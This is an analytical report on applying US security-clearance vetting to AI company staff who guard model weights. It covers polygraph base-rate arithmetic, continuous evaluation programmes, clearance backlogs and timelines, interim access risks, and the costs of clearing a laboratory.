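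Ambition would be equally hard to see. A researcher who plans to found a rival company looks on paper like any other successful researcher. Resentment may not yet exist at the time of the decision, since it often follows a lost promotion or a quarrel over safety. If a foreign service approaches Maya's brother a year after she is cleared, her file will contain his name but no sign of the threat. A foreign service that prepared an agent for the job would make sure the agent's file was clean.

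Investigators could ask about these motives, but an applicant who intends to steal would lie, and there may be no record to contradict her. This is one reason some agencies use polygraph tests, which are supposed to detect lying.

### The polygraph

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. If an agency requires the test and has authority to do so, refusing it normally leads to denial. The rules on failing are more lenient, because ODNI bars agencies from acting against someone solely on an examiner's reading of the charts. But a failure usually leads to more questions, and an admission during that questioning counts as evidence.

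The best-known assessment of the polygraph is *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), by a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The review was prompted by the Energy Department's use of the test to screen staff at its laboratories. The committee calculated the results of testing a hypothetical 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, at two settings. At the sensitive setting, examiners fail people who show even weak signs of deception, in order to catch most spies. At the lenient setting, they fail only people who show strong signs.

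| Setting and result | Spies | Loyal employees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive setting: fail | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 |
| Sensitive setting: pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8,394 |
| Lenient setting: fail | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Lenient setting: pass | 8 | 9,951 | 9,959 |
| Everyone examined | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The committee gave its hypothetical test an accuracy index of 0.90, which it considered higher than anyone could expect from real screening. The index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar shows stronger signs of deception than a randomly chosen honest person, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The National Research Council's chart of 52 laboratory datasets includes reference curves for index values of 0.81 and 0.91, but nearly all of that research tested people about a specific event, such as a staged theft. A screening question like "Did you ever reveal classified information to an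 unauthorized person?" is vaguer, and honest people may worry about how to answer it.

At the sensitive setting, the test catches eight of the ten spies, but only about one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. The reason is that loyal employees outnumber spies so heavily. Before the test, the odds that any one person is a spy are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. A failed test multiplies those odds by the share of spies who fail divided by the share of loyal people who fail:

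odds after failing = (1 / 999) × (0.80 / 0.16) ≈ 1 / 200

The lenient setting fails 20% of spies and about 0.4% of loyal employees, which raises the chance that someone who fails is a spy to roughly 1 in 20. But eight of the ten spies then pass and keep working. To catch eight of the ten and still ensure that most people who fail are spies, examiners would have to fail fewer than 8 of the 9,990 loyal employees, and no known test comes close to that.

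The same arithmetic applies to any check for rare offenders, including checks of debts, foreign relatives or suspicious downloads. Suppose an AI company tests 440 researchers who can reach its weights, one of whom is a spy. At the sensitive setting, the test would have an 80 percent chance of catching the spy and would also fail about 70 loyal researchers. The company would have to investigate everyone who failed, and some would leave. The result improves if spies are more common. A company that foreign services target heavily might think that one researcher in 100 is a spy, in which case about one in 21 people who failed would be a spy, but failing would still be a weak basis for dismissing anyone.

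The National Research Council thought that laboratory studies probably overstated the polygraph's accuracy in the field. Polygraph users argue that the studies understate it, because volunteers in a staged theft have much less to fear than a real spy, but the council found neither a compelling theory nor clear evidence for this. It also warned that a foreign service could train its agents to manipulate their responses. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two polygraphs while he was spying for Moscow.

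Another defence of the polygraph is that other professions rely on imperfect tests too. *A Comparative Analysis of Polygraph with other Screening and Diagnostic Tools* (2003), written for the Defense Department's polygraph institute, compares it with some of them. The committee answered that doctors seldom screen for very rare conditions unless the test is far more accurate than the polygraph or a better test can check the positives. Doctors can follow a suspicious scan with a biopsy, but agencies have no comparable way to confirm disloyalty.

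The strongest case for the polygraph is that people who believe it works may confess or decide not to apply, even if the test is inaccurate. The committee accepted that it probably has some value for these purposes. This benefit is hard to measure, and it is smallest against a trained agent who knows the test's weaknesses. The committee also feared that officials who trusted the test too much would relax other precautions.

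Later research has not settled the argument in the polygraph's favour. In 2011 the American Polygraph Association reviewed the techniques it considers valid and put their accuracy at about 87 percent, excluding inconclusive results. In 2019 the psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar concluded that the quality of the research had changed little and that the 2003 findings still stood. Even if examiners judged both spies and loyal employees with the accuracy the association reported, they would fail about 1,300 loyal employees to catch eight or nine of the ten spies.

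The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers, including most AI companies, from giving polygraph tests to applicants or staff, but it allows federal agencies to test some contractors' employees. An employee who can reach model weights might therefore have to take a polygraph as a condition of government access, but not as an ordinary company rule.

### The Human Reliability Program

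The Energy Department has an additional program, the Human Reliability Program, for people who work with nuclear weapons or could access large amounts of plutonium or enriched uranium. Members must already hold a Q authorization, and they undergo a counterintelligence evaluation that can include a polygraph.

The program differs from an ordinary clearance mainly in how often it checks people. Every year, a supervisor reviews each member's behaviour, medical staff assess the member's physical and mental health, and managers and security officials review the results. Members take random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year. Colleagues must report worrying behaviour, and a supervisor can take someone off sensitive duties immediately while officials investigate a concern.

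The program addresses some of the motives that an initial investigation misses. A supervisor who has to assess Maya every year might notice that she has become angry or withdrawn after a lost promotion, which a search of court records would not reveal. The program is less likely to expose a calm person acting on principle. There appears to be no public study of how many thefts or acts of sabotage it has prevented, and the number would be very hard to measure because such events are so rare.

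An AI company could copy the supervisor's review and the duty to report concerns fairly easily. Medical and psychological checks would be harder to copy, because the Americans with Disabilities Act generally allows employers to examine current staff only when the examination is job-related and necessary for the business. A company might be able to justify examining a few people who can copy weights, but it would struggle to justify examining every researcher. The checks could also discourage researchers from seeing a therapist if they expect to lose their jobs for it. ODNI's guidelines try to avoid this by forbidding officials to draw negative conclusions from counselling alone.

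### When the investigation itself fails

All this assumes that someone has done the checks. In January 2014 the Justice Department accused USIS, then the government's largest background-investigation contractor, of submitting unfinished files. The government had joined a lawsuit by Blake Percival, a former USIS manager. USIS's contract required it to review the quality of each investigation before sending it in. According to the complaint, the company skipped that review in at least 665,000 cases between 2008 and 2012, about 40 percent of its total, to meet revenue targets.

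No court ruled on these allegations. In August 2015 USIS's parent company settled by giving up at least $30 million that it said the government owed it. Many of the unreviewed files may have been adequate, but an adjudicator who received a file marked complete had no easy way to tell whether it was. USIS had also carried out Edward Snowden's 2011 reinvestigation.

An AI company that pays a background-check firm by the file would create the same incentive. It could reduce the risk by having someone else repeat a random sample of the investigations and by paying the firm the same whether or not a case takes longer than planned. The federal government still lacked measures of how good its investigations were long after USIS lost its contract, which was part of the reason GAO put the clearance process on its list of high-risk programmes in 2018.

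Even thorough investigations can do harm if their files are stolen. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which then ran most federal background investigations, disclosed that hackers had stolen records on 21.5 million people. About 19.7 million of them had applied for an investigation, and most of the others were applicants' spouses or partners. The hackers also took about 5.6 million people's fingerprints. US officials and outside investigators linked the theft to China.

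The stolen records included completed questionnaires, in which applicants report their own debts, relatives abroad, past drug use and other weaknesses that adjudicators look for. A foreign service could use these answers to decide whom to approach and how. Even a questionnaire that reports no weaknesses shows that the person applied for a sensitive job and names the people closest to them. If Maya's questionnaire were stolen, the thieves would know where to find her brother.

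An AI company that copied the questionnaire would create a smaller version of the same target. Files on its 40 weight custodians would give an attacker a list of the people most worth recruiting and the best ways to reach them. Thiergart and colleagues propose that every employee fill in a private version of the form, which would enlarge that target without adding much protection. If government investigators did the checks and returned only a recommendation, some of the sensitive information would be held by the government instead of the company. A company that keeps its own files could store them separately from its ordinary personnel system, limit access to a few people, and delete the details after making a decision, keeping only what it needs for later checks or an appeal.

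## How long a clearance takes and why queues form

Maya's employer should expect to wait about eight months before she can start classified work. An initial Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee takes 243 days on average, according to the latest DCSA figures, which ClearanceJobs reported in September 2026. Initiation takes 20 of those days, the investigation 97 and adjudication 126. A Secret clearance averages 197 days, including 117 for adjudication.

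The length of the last stage is surprising, because an adjudicator works from a finished file, while an investigator has to find and interview people. Files probably spend most of those 126 days waiting for review. Difficult cases also raise the average, since the government must let applicants respond to its concerns before denying them a clearance. Henderson, writing for ClearanceJobs, imagines one applicant who is cleared in 90 days and another who waits 300 because of such problems.

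### Which cases the averages include

Officials also publish much lower figures, mostly because the figures measure different things. The contractor figures in the table come from DCSA by way of ClearanceJobs and its *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). The others come from the Performance Accountability Council, whose "high-risk" category includes Top Secret cases.

| What the clock covers | Whose cases | Cases in the average | Period | Days |
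|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole process, Top Secret | Contractors | All | Reported September 2026 | 243 |
| Whole process, Top Secret | Contractors | Fastest 90% | October to December 2025 | 227 |
| Whole process, high-risk posts | Government-wide | Fastest 90% | October to December 2025 | 205 |
| Whole process, high-risk posts | Government-wide | Fastest 90% | January to March 2026 | 148 |
| Investigation only, high-risk posts | DCSA | All | April to June 2026 | 82 |
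| Investigation only, high-risk posts | DCSA | Fastest 90% | April to June 2026 | 67 |

Congress introduced the "fastest 90%" measure in 2004. Agencies leave out the slowest tenth of their cases and average the rest. The council began switching to all cases with its report for April to June 2026, the third quarter of the government's fiscal year 2026, because the old measure hid the longest waits. The two investigation figures for that quarter give a rough idea of how long those waits are:

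average for the slowest tenth = (82 − 0.9 × 67) / 0.1 ≈ 217 days

For the slowest tenth of applicants, the investigation alone takes more than three times the average for everyone else. Researchers with relatives abroad and a dozen foreign co-authors probably fall into that tenth more often than other applicants, so an AI company shouldn't plan around the faster average.

The government-wide figure is also a poor basis for planning, because it averages contractors with civil servants and a large number of military recruits. In the last quarter of 2025, when both figures covered the fastest 90 percent of cases, contractors waited 22 days longer than the government-wide average.

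The government-wide time fell from 205 days to 148 in one quarter, and the council expected it to stay near that level in the next. The goal is 75 days. Contractors' average appears to have risen from 227 days to 243, but the later number includes the slowest cases and the earlier one does not, so their waits may also have shortened.

### Errors in the published times

GAO audited ODNI's clearance data and found most of it unreliable. It checked 42 statistics on timeliness from the third quarter of fiscal 2024 and found 36 of them, or 86 percent, inaccurate. About a third of the 42 were off by 20 percent or more.

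One mistake at DCSA accounted for 30 of the 36. ODNI had told agencies to remove the tenth of cases that took longest overall, then use the remaining cases for every average. DCSA removed a separate slowest tenth for each stage. Suppose ten people apply, and one finishes last because of a very slow investigation. Another waits longest for adjudication but gets through everything else quickly. ODNI's rule would remove only the first person from the averages. DCSA would have removed the second person from the adjudication average, which made adjudication look faster than it was.

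The error affected data published from 2020 to 2024. At the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, it made the initiation stage appear to take 28 days when it took 36. It also made the Defense Department appear to have met a goal for contractors that it had missed. DCSA corrected its method starting in the first quarter of fiscal 2025, so stage times from before and after that change were calculated differently and are not directly comparable.

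ODNI also counted only from the day the applicant submitted the questionnaire. This left out the time spent filling it in, which officials put at 3 to 10 days, and the 2 to 5 days that corrections could take. Under the reforms, the count starts when the agency first asks for information.

GAO's findings don't prove that the latest figures are wrong, because it used 2024 data and examined only seven agencies, though those agencies report on more than 90 percent of clearance holders. But the Performance Accountability Council's recent reports also disagree with each other. For January to March 2026, the council first gave 57 days for the fastest 90 percent of high-risk investigations, and a quarter later it gave 90 days for the same period. The first number may cover only the end of the quarter, when investigations were fastest. An employer who relied on it would have expected Maya's investigation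 to finish a month too early.

### The backlog since 2018

DCSA calls its unfinished investigations its inventory. As the agency's acting director, Overbaugh told Congress in February that the inventory peaked at 725,000 cases in April 2018 (*Overbaugh Written Statement*, 2026). Later figures from the Performance Accountability Council show a long fall and then a recent rise.

| End of quarter | Cases waiting |
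|---|---|
| September 2024 | 259,000 |
| March 2025 | 215,000 |
| September 2025 | 162,000 |
| December 2025 | 109,000 |
| March 2026 | 101,000 |
| June 2026 | 121,000 |

Overbaugh gave a higher number for September 2024, just over 290,000. He also reported a record low of about 100,000 in January 2026. The council's supplementary figure for that low is 98,000.

The size of the queue matters because it predicts how long people wait. Queueing theory has a simple rule for this, called Little's law: in a steady queue, the average time in it equals the number of cases waiting divided by the number finished each day. Overbaugh's figures for fiscal 2025 add up to about a million investigations, leaving out 1.6 million quick criminal-history checks. That is roughly 2,740 a day:

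121,000 / 2,740 ≈ 44 days

At a pace of about a million cases a year, a queue of 259,000 cases, as in 2024, would mean an average of about 95 days per case. Top Secret cases take longer than that because they involve more work than the Secret and public-trust cases that make up most of the million.

Two official documents disagree about how far the queue has grown since its low point. The Performance Accountability Council's main report gives 121,000 cases for the third quarter of fiscal 2026, while its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives more than 152,000. The council does not explain the difference, but the most likely reason is that the larger number includes investigations opened to follow up alerts about people who already hold clearances. The supplement lists 27,000 of these, up from 9,000 a quarter earlier, which would account for most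 of the 31,000-case difference.

One weakness of this explanation is that the main report also attributes the rise in its own, smaller total to alert follow-ups, so that total may include at least some of them. The two numbers may also describe different dates in the quarter. The queue is growing again on both counts, by a fifth on one and by more than half on the other. In its previous report, the council predicted that the inventory would fall below 100,000 by the end of September.

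### Why the queue grows

Demand for clearances can rise within weeks, but recruiting and training new investigators takes months. The Performance Accountability Council attributes part of the recent rise to requests from the military and other agencies for urgent posts, seasonal hiring and people moving to more sensitive jobs. ClearanceJobs reports that contractors have also submitted more new cases since February.

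Shortages of investigators caused much of the 2018 peak. In 2014 the government dropped USIS, a contractor accused of submitting unfinished files, and lost much of its fieldwork capacity, which other firms took years to replace. There is less public evidence on staffing today, although Henderson lists hiring freezes at DCSA among the factors that still affect the queue. Dropping a careless contractor was probably right, but hundreds of thousands of people waited longer because of it, and other efforts to make vetting stricter could have the same effect.

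Alerts from continuous vetting now add to the queue for investigators. *Personnel Vetting*, GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee (Czyz, 2026), put the number of alerts at about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 and more than 100,000 by the third quarter of fiscal 2025. Most alerts don't need a new investigation, but those that do compete with new applications for the same investigators. Monitoring cleared people more closely therefore makes applicants wait longer unless staffing also increases.

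The government's new computer system, the National Background Investigation Services, is also years late. The Defense Department began work on it in 2016, after the theft of the personnel files, and expected to finish in 2019. DCSA paused the project in early 2024 and now aims to complete development by the end of fiscal 2027. Czyz found the project's cost estimate reliable but its schedule still unreliable, partly because managers had not worked out which delays would hold up the whole project. Meanwhile, staff work on old systems, and adjudicators spend time on simple cases that software could settle. Overbaugh told the subcommittee's parent committee that earlier assurances from DCSA's leaders had been "too rosy".

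Adjudication has its own queue, which the inventory of investigations does not measure. DCSA cut the time for the fastest 90 percent of high-risk investigations from 157 days in the summer of 2025 to 67 by the spring of 2026. Finished files then reached adjudicators faster, but adjudicators did not necessarily have more time for them. ClearanceJobs reported that in the last quarter of 2025, adjudication of contractors' cases slowed even though their Top Secret clearances took less time overall.

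### Britain's Developed Vetting

Britain's smaller system has had similar trouble. People who need frequent, unsupervised access to top-secret material must pass Developed Vetting, which one agency, United Kingdom Security Vetting, handles for most of government. A vetting officer checks records and finances, contacts referees and interviews the candidate, often for several hours.

In January 2023 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, reported that the agency had been missing its targets for these cases. Demand had rebounded after the pandemic and the agency was short of staff. Both problems are also among the main causes of long queues in the United States, which suggests that American bureaucracy is not the only reason for such queues.

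It is difficult to say which country is faster, because the British agency measures itself by the share of cases it finishes within a set time, while DCSA publishes averages. The British measure is more useful to an employer because it indicates how likely a recruit is to be ready by a given date. Henderson wants DCSA to publish the full spread of waiting times every month.

### Whether AI can shorten the wait

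DCSA hopes AI will speed up background checks, which extra staff have not done. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, DiMolfetta (2026) quotes an agency official who described using AI "to make these little tiny decisions" and then passing the results to a person. The article gives no measurements and does not name a system, so the claim is hard to check directly.

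Software can sort thousands of pages of records in minutes, so a file that waited months for someone to read it might wait only hours. The whole process would shorten by much less. If AI cut adjudication of contractors' Top Secret cases from 126 days to one day, initiation and investigation would still take 117 days, so the average applicant would wait 118. Much of that time is spent waiting for things AI doesn't control, such as a reply from a slow former employer or the return of a reference who is on holiday.

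The best official measurement of automation is far more modest, and it concerns eVetting, a DCSA service that applies fixed rules to simple cases and approves those with little or nothing against them. The Performance Accountability Council says eVetting gets people in qualifying moderate-risk posts to work more than 20 days sooner. Agencies use it for Secret-level and public-trust cases, and 39 of a planned 68 had adopted it by June 2026. The council reports no similar time saving for Top Secret cases, where a person still evaluates the file.

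The recent fall in investigation times is real progress, but it began well before the official made the claim in June 2026, and the council credits it to changes in how DCSA runs its work. If AI were already removing months, the reduction would appear in contractors' end-to-end time, which is still 243 days.

### What AI staff would add to the queue

The government could vet the staff of the leading AI companies without much difficulty. The invented company described earlier has 2,000 employees, of whom 440 administer weights or work directly on models. Five such companies would submit 2,200 cases if they vetted only those people, and 10,000 if they vetted everyone. Overbaugh counted 142,800 Top Secret investigations in fiscal 2025, or about 391 a day. If DCSA had no spare capacity, a single batch of AI cases would delay everyone behind it by the number of days needed to process it.

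| Extra cases | Share of a year's Top Secret investigations | Added delay | Added delay if each case takes twice the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.4% | 5 days | 10 days |
| 10,000 | 7.0% | 26 days | 51 days |

The last column accounts for researchers' foreign contacts, which make them slower to investigate. Even 10,000 cases would be only half of the whole queue's growth between March and June 2026. But if 10,000 new cases arrived every year and DCSA hired nobody to handle them, the delay would grow by 26 days each year.

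These national averages may understate the strain in the San Francisco area. Most of the leading companies are there, as are many of the colleagues and neighbours whom investigators would want to interview. A few thousand cases from the area in the same month could overwhelm local investigators. DCSA could send investigators from elsewhere or do more interviews by video, though Overbaugh said the agency still had significant work to do to adopt video interviews.

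Companies new to the process would also lose time to mistakes. DCSA told GAO that it finds errors in 5 percent of applications, and the US Agency for International Development found them in half. When an investigating agency sends a case back because of missing fingerprints or an incomplete form, fixing the problem takes an average of 12.5 days, according to the Performance Accountability Council.

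A company could avoid the government's queue by running its own investigations, but the firms with experienced investigators also work for the government. A well-funded AI industry that offered better pay could draw them away from government cases and lengthen the queue, even if it submitted no cases itself.

### Access on a preliminary determination

The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 percent of workers start after a preliminary determination, before the full process is finished. Agencies reported that these determinations took an average of 24 days for high-risk posts and 11 days for moderate-risk posts between April and June 2026.

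These averages are based on partial reporting. Only about half of agencies had answered the council's request the quarter before, and they measured the time in different ways. Agencies that can produce the numbers are probably better organised than those that can't, so the true average is likely longer.

A preliminary determination rests on a few quick checks, made before investigators have spoken to colleagues and neighbours or looked closely at relatives abroad. An applicant who lists a brother at a foreign state laboratory will probably have to wait for the full investigation, while a foreign agent with a prepared clean record might pass in under a month.

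If a company let new staff read model weights once they had interim clearance, and the rest of the process took as long as it does for contractors, they would have access for about seven months before anyone made a final decision. A later refusal would end their access but could not recover a copy they had already made. Other secrets have the same problem, but an employee with interim access to documents usually sees them a few at a time, whereas weights are a single file or set of files that would be lost all at once.

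Most of a company's custodians would already be working with the weights when it adopted the scheme, vetted only by an ordinary background check. Taking all 40 off the servers for eight months would leave nobody to run the systems. The company could instead keep them working and do a preliminary check on each within a month, which would improve on its earlier vetting. It could then send the full investigations through in groups, starting with the people who have the widest access.

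While they wait, new recruits could do work that doesn't require the weights, or query the model through an interface that prevents copying them. Since an idle researcher is expensive, the company would be under pressure to make exceptions, which tend to last. In January 2025 President Trump allowed some White House staff interim access to Top Secret information for up to six months. Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust* cites a report that one aide, who may have been among them, worked at the White House for more than a year before submitting the forms for a normal investigation. She has since received a clearance.

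A company could prevent this by automatically ending interim access on a fixed date. A six-month limit would run out two months before the average contractor's Top Secret case is finished, so the company would regularly lock out people who had done nothing wrong. A one-year limit would cover most cases, but it would also give a dishonest recruit a year of access.

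## What it would cost to clear an AI laboratory

The US government charges $5,890 for a Tier 5 investigation, the background check for Top Secret access. An AI company spends about that much every four or five days on a researcher who costs it $500,000 a year. The fees are a small part of the cost of clearing a laboratory. The company loses more from the work that people cannot do while they wait, and spends more on the security programme it has to run for them.

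### What the government charges

The table lists the main prices for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. They come from the catalogue that DCSA (2025) published a year ahead.

| Service | Price per person |
|---|---|
| Tier 5 investigation, standard | $5,890 |
| Tier 5 investigation, priority | $6,361 |
| Tier 5 with adjudication, for the Defense Department | $6,240 |
| High Tier investigation, so far for early adopters only | $6,000 |
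| Tier 3 investigation, for Secret access | $455 |
| International coverage, when a case requires it | $990 |
| Continuous vetting, for a year | $83.40, or $94.80 with adjudication for the Defense Department |
| Quick record checks for a preliminary determination | Free |

A Tier 5 investigation costs thirteen times as much as a Tier 3 because investigators have to go out and interview people. DCSA also sells parts of the investigation separately, at $1,139 for a full interview with the applicant, $424 for an interview with someone who knows the applicant and $275 for a record search. At these prices, one interview with the applicant, six with other people and five record searches would cost $5,058. That is a rough estimate of what a company would spend to copy the investigation privately, since a private firm might charge more or less.

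Foreign ties make a Tier 3 investigation, the cheaper kind, much more expensive. If a case needs overseas checks and an extra interview, DCSA adds $990 and $1,056 respectively, which brings the bill to about $2,500. A Tier 5 case with international coverage costs $6,880. High Tier spreads the cost of such extras across all cases, so a laboratory would save $880 on each employee with relatives and co-authors abroad.

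The price of a Tier 5 investigation rose by a third in two years, from $4,435 in fiscal 2024 to $5,890 in fiscal 2026, according to DCSA's *Billing Rates & Resources*. Most of the rise came from the end of a one-time 18 percent cut, which DCSA (2023) announced to return excess cash to customers. A 10 percent increase in fiscal 2026 then began a plan to charge the full cost of the work, after six years of level or falling prices. DCSA's explanation appears in the National Institutes of Health's *Billing Rates for Badges & Investigation Services*.

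DCSA had told agencies to expect a similar increase for fiscal 2027 but dropped it, crediting savings in its own processes. Jones was still warning employers about the increase in July 2026, in *What Sponsoring a Clearance Actually Costs a Company*. The price has barely changed since fiscal 2018, when a Tier 5 investigation cost $5,596. It excludes the cost of developing DCSA's delayed computer system, which the Defense Department funds separately.

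### Who pays the fee

DCSA bills government agencies, and a company cannot open an account. DCSA generally refuses orders from an agency that has not committed the money. The Defense Department budgets for contractors' clearances using forecasts that companies submit each year, as DCSA's *PSI requirements for Industry data collection through NISS* (2025) explains.

The government has long paid to investigate contractors' staff. In fiscal 2010 it spent $218 million on these investigations, and no Defense Department contractor paid for its own, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Much Does It Really Cost to Get a Security Clearance* (2011). Government Executive's *Dropping the Price Point for Doing Background Investigations May Help Improve Vetting* (2022) also calls it a myth that the contracting company pays. Jones is more cautious and thinks who pays depends on the contract. An AI company whose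 staff needed clearances for classified Defense Department work would almost certainly pay nothing for the investigations.

That arrangement covers people who need classified information, but it is unclear who would pay to vet staff who guard a company's own commercial weights. The White House memorandum that offered companies help with vetting made all its provisions subject to available funds, so agencies might ask the companies to pay.

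The nuclear industry already works that way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers the cost of an investigation from the plant operator or other licensee that requested access for its employee, as NRC (2022) describes. The formula is in eCFR's *Approval for processing applicants for access authorization*, the online text of the regulation. The commission takes DCSA's price and adds 90.2 percent for its own processing:

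$5,890 × 1.902 ≈ $11,200

If the employee already holds an equivalent clearance from another agency, the commission may accept it and charge $95.

### Budgets for 200 and 2,000 people

The hypothetical company described earlier has 2,000 employees, of whom 40 to 440 need to read the weights, depending on how its researchers work. Suppose it gives 200 employees access. The table compares vetting only those 200 with vetting all 2,000, assuming that half of each group needs international coverage.

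| Item | 200 people | 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 5 investigations | $1,178,000 | $11,780,000 |
| International coverage for half | $99,000 | $990,000 |
| Continuous vetting, first year | $16,680 | $166,800 |
| Total for the first year | about $1.3 million | about $12.9 million |
| Investigations alone at the nuclear regulator's rate | about $2.2 million | about $22.4 million |

Grading jobs before vetting people would save the company most of the basic fees. If it bought Tier 5 investigations for the 200 and Tier 3 for the other 1,800, the fees would come to about $2 million instead of $11.8 million.

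The fees also fall sharply after the first year. If 30 of the 200 leave each year and the company replaces them, it pays about $177,000 for 30 new investigations and roughly $17,000 for continuous vetting. Either budget would be tiny compared with DCSA's revenue. Its working capital fund, which receives customers' payments, was expected to collect about $1.85 billion in fiscal 2026, according to OpenOMB's *Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency Working Capital*.

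### The cost of waiting

A contractor's employee waits 243 days on average for a Top Secret clearance. If she can do nothing useful in that time and costs her employer $500,000 a year, the loss is:

$500,000 × 243 / 365 ≈ $333,000

At an assumed $500,000 a year for pay, benefits and overheads, the wait would cost more than fifty times the fee. That assumption may be low for a leading researcher, and it leaves out the value of the results that the company would get months late. Even at $100,000 a year, the wait would cost about $67,000, or eleven times the fee.

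If all 200 people stopped work at once, the company would lose about $67 million. But existing staff could keep working while investigators checked them, so the cost of waiting would come mainly from new recruits.

Preliminary determinations cut it substantially. Agencies recently took an average of 24 days to make one for high-risk posts, which would cost about $33,000 in idle time. Jones gives a shorter time for contractors, about seven days, but that figure dates from 2022. Some recruits will not get an early decision, however, and those people wait for the full process. About 80 percent of federal workers start on a preliminary determination. If the same share of AI recruits did, the average loss would be:

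0.8 × $33,000 + 0.2 × $333,000 ≈ $93,000

Almost three quarters of that sum comes from the one in five recruits who wait the full 243 days. If foreign ties delayed half of the recruits, the average would rise to about $183,000.

The company can also give recruits work that doesn't require the weights. If that work is worth 80 percent of what they would otherwise do, the company loses a fifth of their cost during the wait.

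| What recruits do while they wait | Average loss per recruit | Loss on 30 recruits a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, for 243 days | $333,000 | $10 million |
| Nothing, until a preliminary determination or, for one in five, full clearance | $93,000 | $2.8 million |
| Useful uncleared work for 243 days | $67,000 | $2 million |
| Useful uncleared work until a preliminary determination or full clearance | $19,000 | $0.6 million |

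Even the lowest figure is three times the fee. The 80 percent is a guess, and it probably fits researchers better than custodians, because someone hired to run the servers that store the weights can do little of that job without access to the weights.

The company could look for custodians who already hold clearances. According to Jones, DCSA took an average of one day to transfer a clearance between organisations in early fiscal 2025, and the new employer needs no fresh investigation. The transfer works only if the new job also requires classified access. Defence contractors and national laboratories employ many cleared system administrators whose work resembles a custodian's, but cleared machine-learning researchers are probably much scarcer.

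Priority service is worth the money for any company that has to pay idle staff. It costs $471 more than the standard Tier 5 investigation, so if idle time costs $1,370 a day, it pays for itself by saving more than about eight hours. DCSA's catalogue gives no estimate of the time saved. For a contractor's employee, the agency paying for the investigation would have to choose priority service.

Preliminary determinations save $240,000 on the average recruit, but they let people who have been only partly checked have access to the weights for months.

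Some official evidence suggests that waiting is expensive in defence work too. In March 2026 Jeff Spinnanger, a Defense Department official, described an Air Force pilot scheme to NISPPAC (2026), a committee of officials and contractors that advises on industrial security. He said it had shortened the approval of contractors for intelligence compartments by 60 to 80 percent and recovered about $100 million a year in billable work. The minutes do not include the calculation, and the delay concerns only one step in one military department.

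The director of the office that hears contractors' clearance appeals told the same meeting that 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. At that rate, four of the company's 200 people would wait and then be denied. The number could be higher, because the 98 percent includes people who had already been cleared once, and because AI researchers have more foreign ties than most applicants. The company would have to move each person who was denied to other work or replace them, and then wait again for someone else to be cleared.

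### Running a cleared company

A company needs a facility clearance before its staff can do classified work under contract. More than 12,500 facilities have one, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026). Each has to run a security programme and an insider-threat programme. Defense Department guidance sets a baseline of one DCSA review every 12 or 18 months, but DCSA decides the actual frequency. It carried out about 4,600 reviews in fiscal 2025, so the average facility probably goes more than two years between them. The company must also appoint a facility security officer, who has to be a US citizen with a clearance at the company's level. This is a fixed cost, so it is much higher per person for a company that clears five people than for one that clears 200.

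The government's share of the cost is easier to measure. DCSA spent $163 million on industrial security in fiscal 2025, or about $13,000 per cleared facility, although that total includes developing a new computer system.

Companies' spending on clearances is poorly documented. In 2011 ClearanceJobs called the cost of processing and maintaining clearances "largely unknown". Government estimates cover everything companies spend to protect classified information. The National Archives' *2005 Report on Cost Estimates for Security Classification Activities* gives $1.5 billion for 2005, and its *2006 Cost Report* gives $1.2 billion for 2006. Both estimates came from samples of companies that volunteered, so part of the difference is probably chance. For the invented company, a security office of five people at an assumed $250,000 each would cost $1.25 million a year, about as much as all 200 investigations.

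An AI company may find the approval process harder than the annual cost. The government first examines whether foreign owners, lenders or partners could influence the company. MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026) found that this review, together with any safeguards it leads to, commonly takes 40 weeks or more, longer than the average employee waits for a clearance. Preparing the ownership form alone takes months. One question covers any agreement with foreign persons, and an industry representative told NISPPAC that it forces companies to collect details of irrelevant commercial deals. A company with overseas investors and customers in a hundred countries would have many agreements to document.

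MITRE also found that agencies are often unwilling to sponsor new companies or do not understand how. Its evidence comes from companies that would benefit from lighter rules. MITRE says it drew on 6,734 companies, but about 6,600 took part only through trade councils or security firms. The complaints are still plausible because the contractors on NISPPAC describe several of the same delays.

Secure rooms add more time. Contractors told NISPPAC that the government takes 12 to 18 months to accredit one. There appears to be no official price list for building them, and the cost depends on size, location and purpose. A company can avoid building one if its cleared staff work only at an agency's site, since a facility clearance does not require it to store classified material. That would not help protect the weights, which are on the company's own machines. A company that followed the draft SL5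 standard would need specially built rooms for everyone who works on the protected network, even if it held no government secrets.

People who work in such rooms cannot work from home. Some defence contractors use government-approved kits to reach the Pentagon's Secret network from home, but an industry representative asked NISPPAC to allow the kits inside company facilities instead, because he thought home use was a security risk. The draft standard would also require custodians to give notice when they travel. A researcher who flies to several conferences a year and visits family abroad might accept this, ask for more money or go to a competitor.

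No published study appears to measure how many AI researchers would decline a job on these terms, or how much extra pay would persuade them. Jones reports that cleared workers earn a premium in the defence market. But employers pay it mainly because those workers can start at once, so it is a poor guide to what people want in return for restrictions. Even a 5 percent raise for the company's 200 vetted staff would cost $5 million a year, four times the one-time cost of their investigations.

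### Set against a laboratory's spending

In total, clearing the 200 people would cost between $3 million and $18 million in the first year, excluding any secure rooms. The lower figure assumes that recruits do useful work while they wait, that most receive preliminary determinations and that pay does not rise. The higher figure assumes that recruits are idle while they wait and that the laboratory pays the 5 percent premium. Both figures include the five-person security office.

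The lower estimate is 4 percent of the $78 million that RAND cited as GPT-4's training cost, and the higher estimate is 22 percent. Later models almost certainly cost more to train, so the percentages would be lower for a current model. A leading laboratory could afford this, but the sum is large enough that managers might question it.

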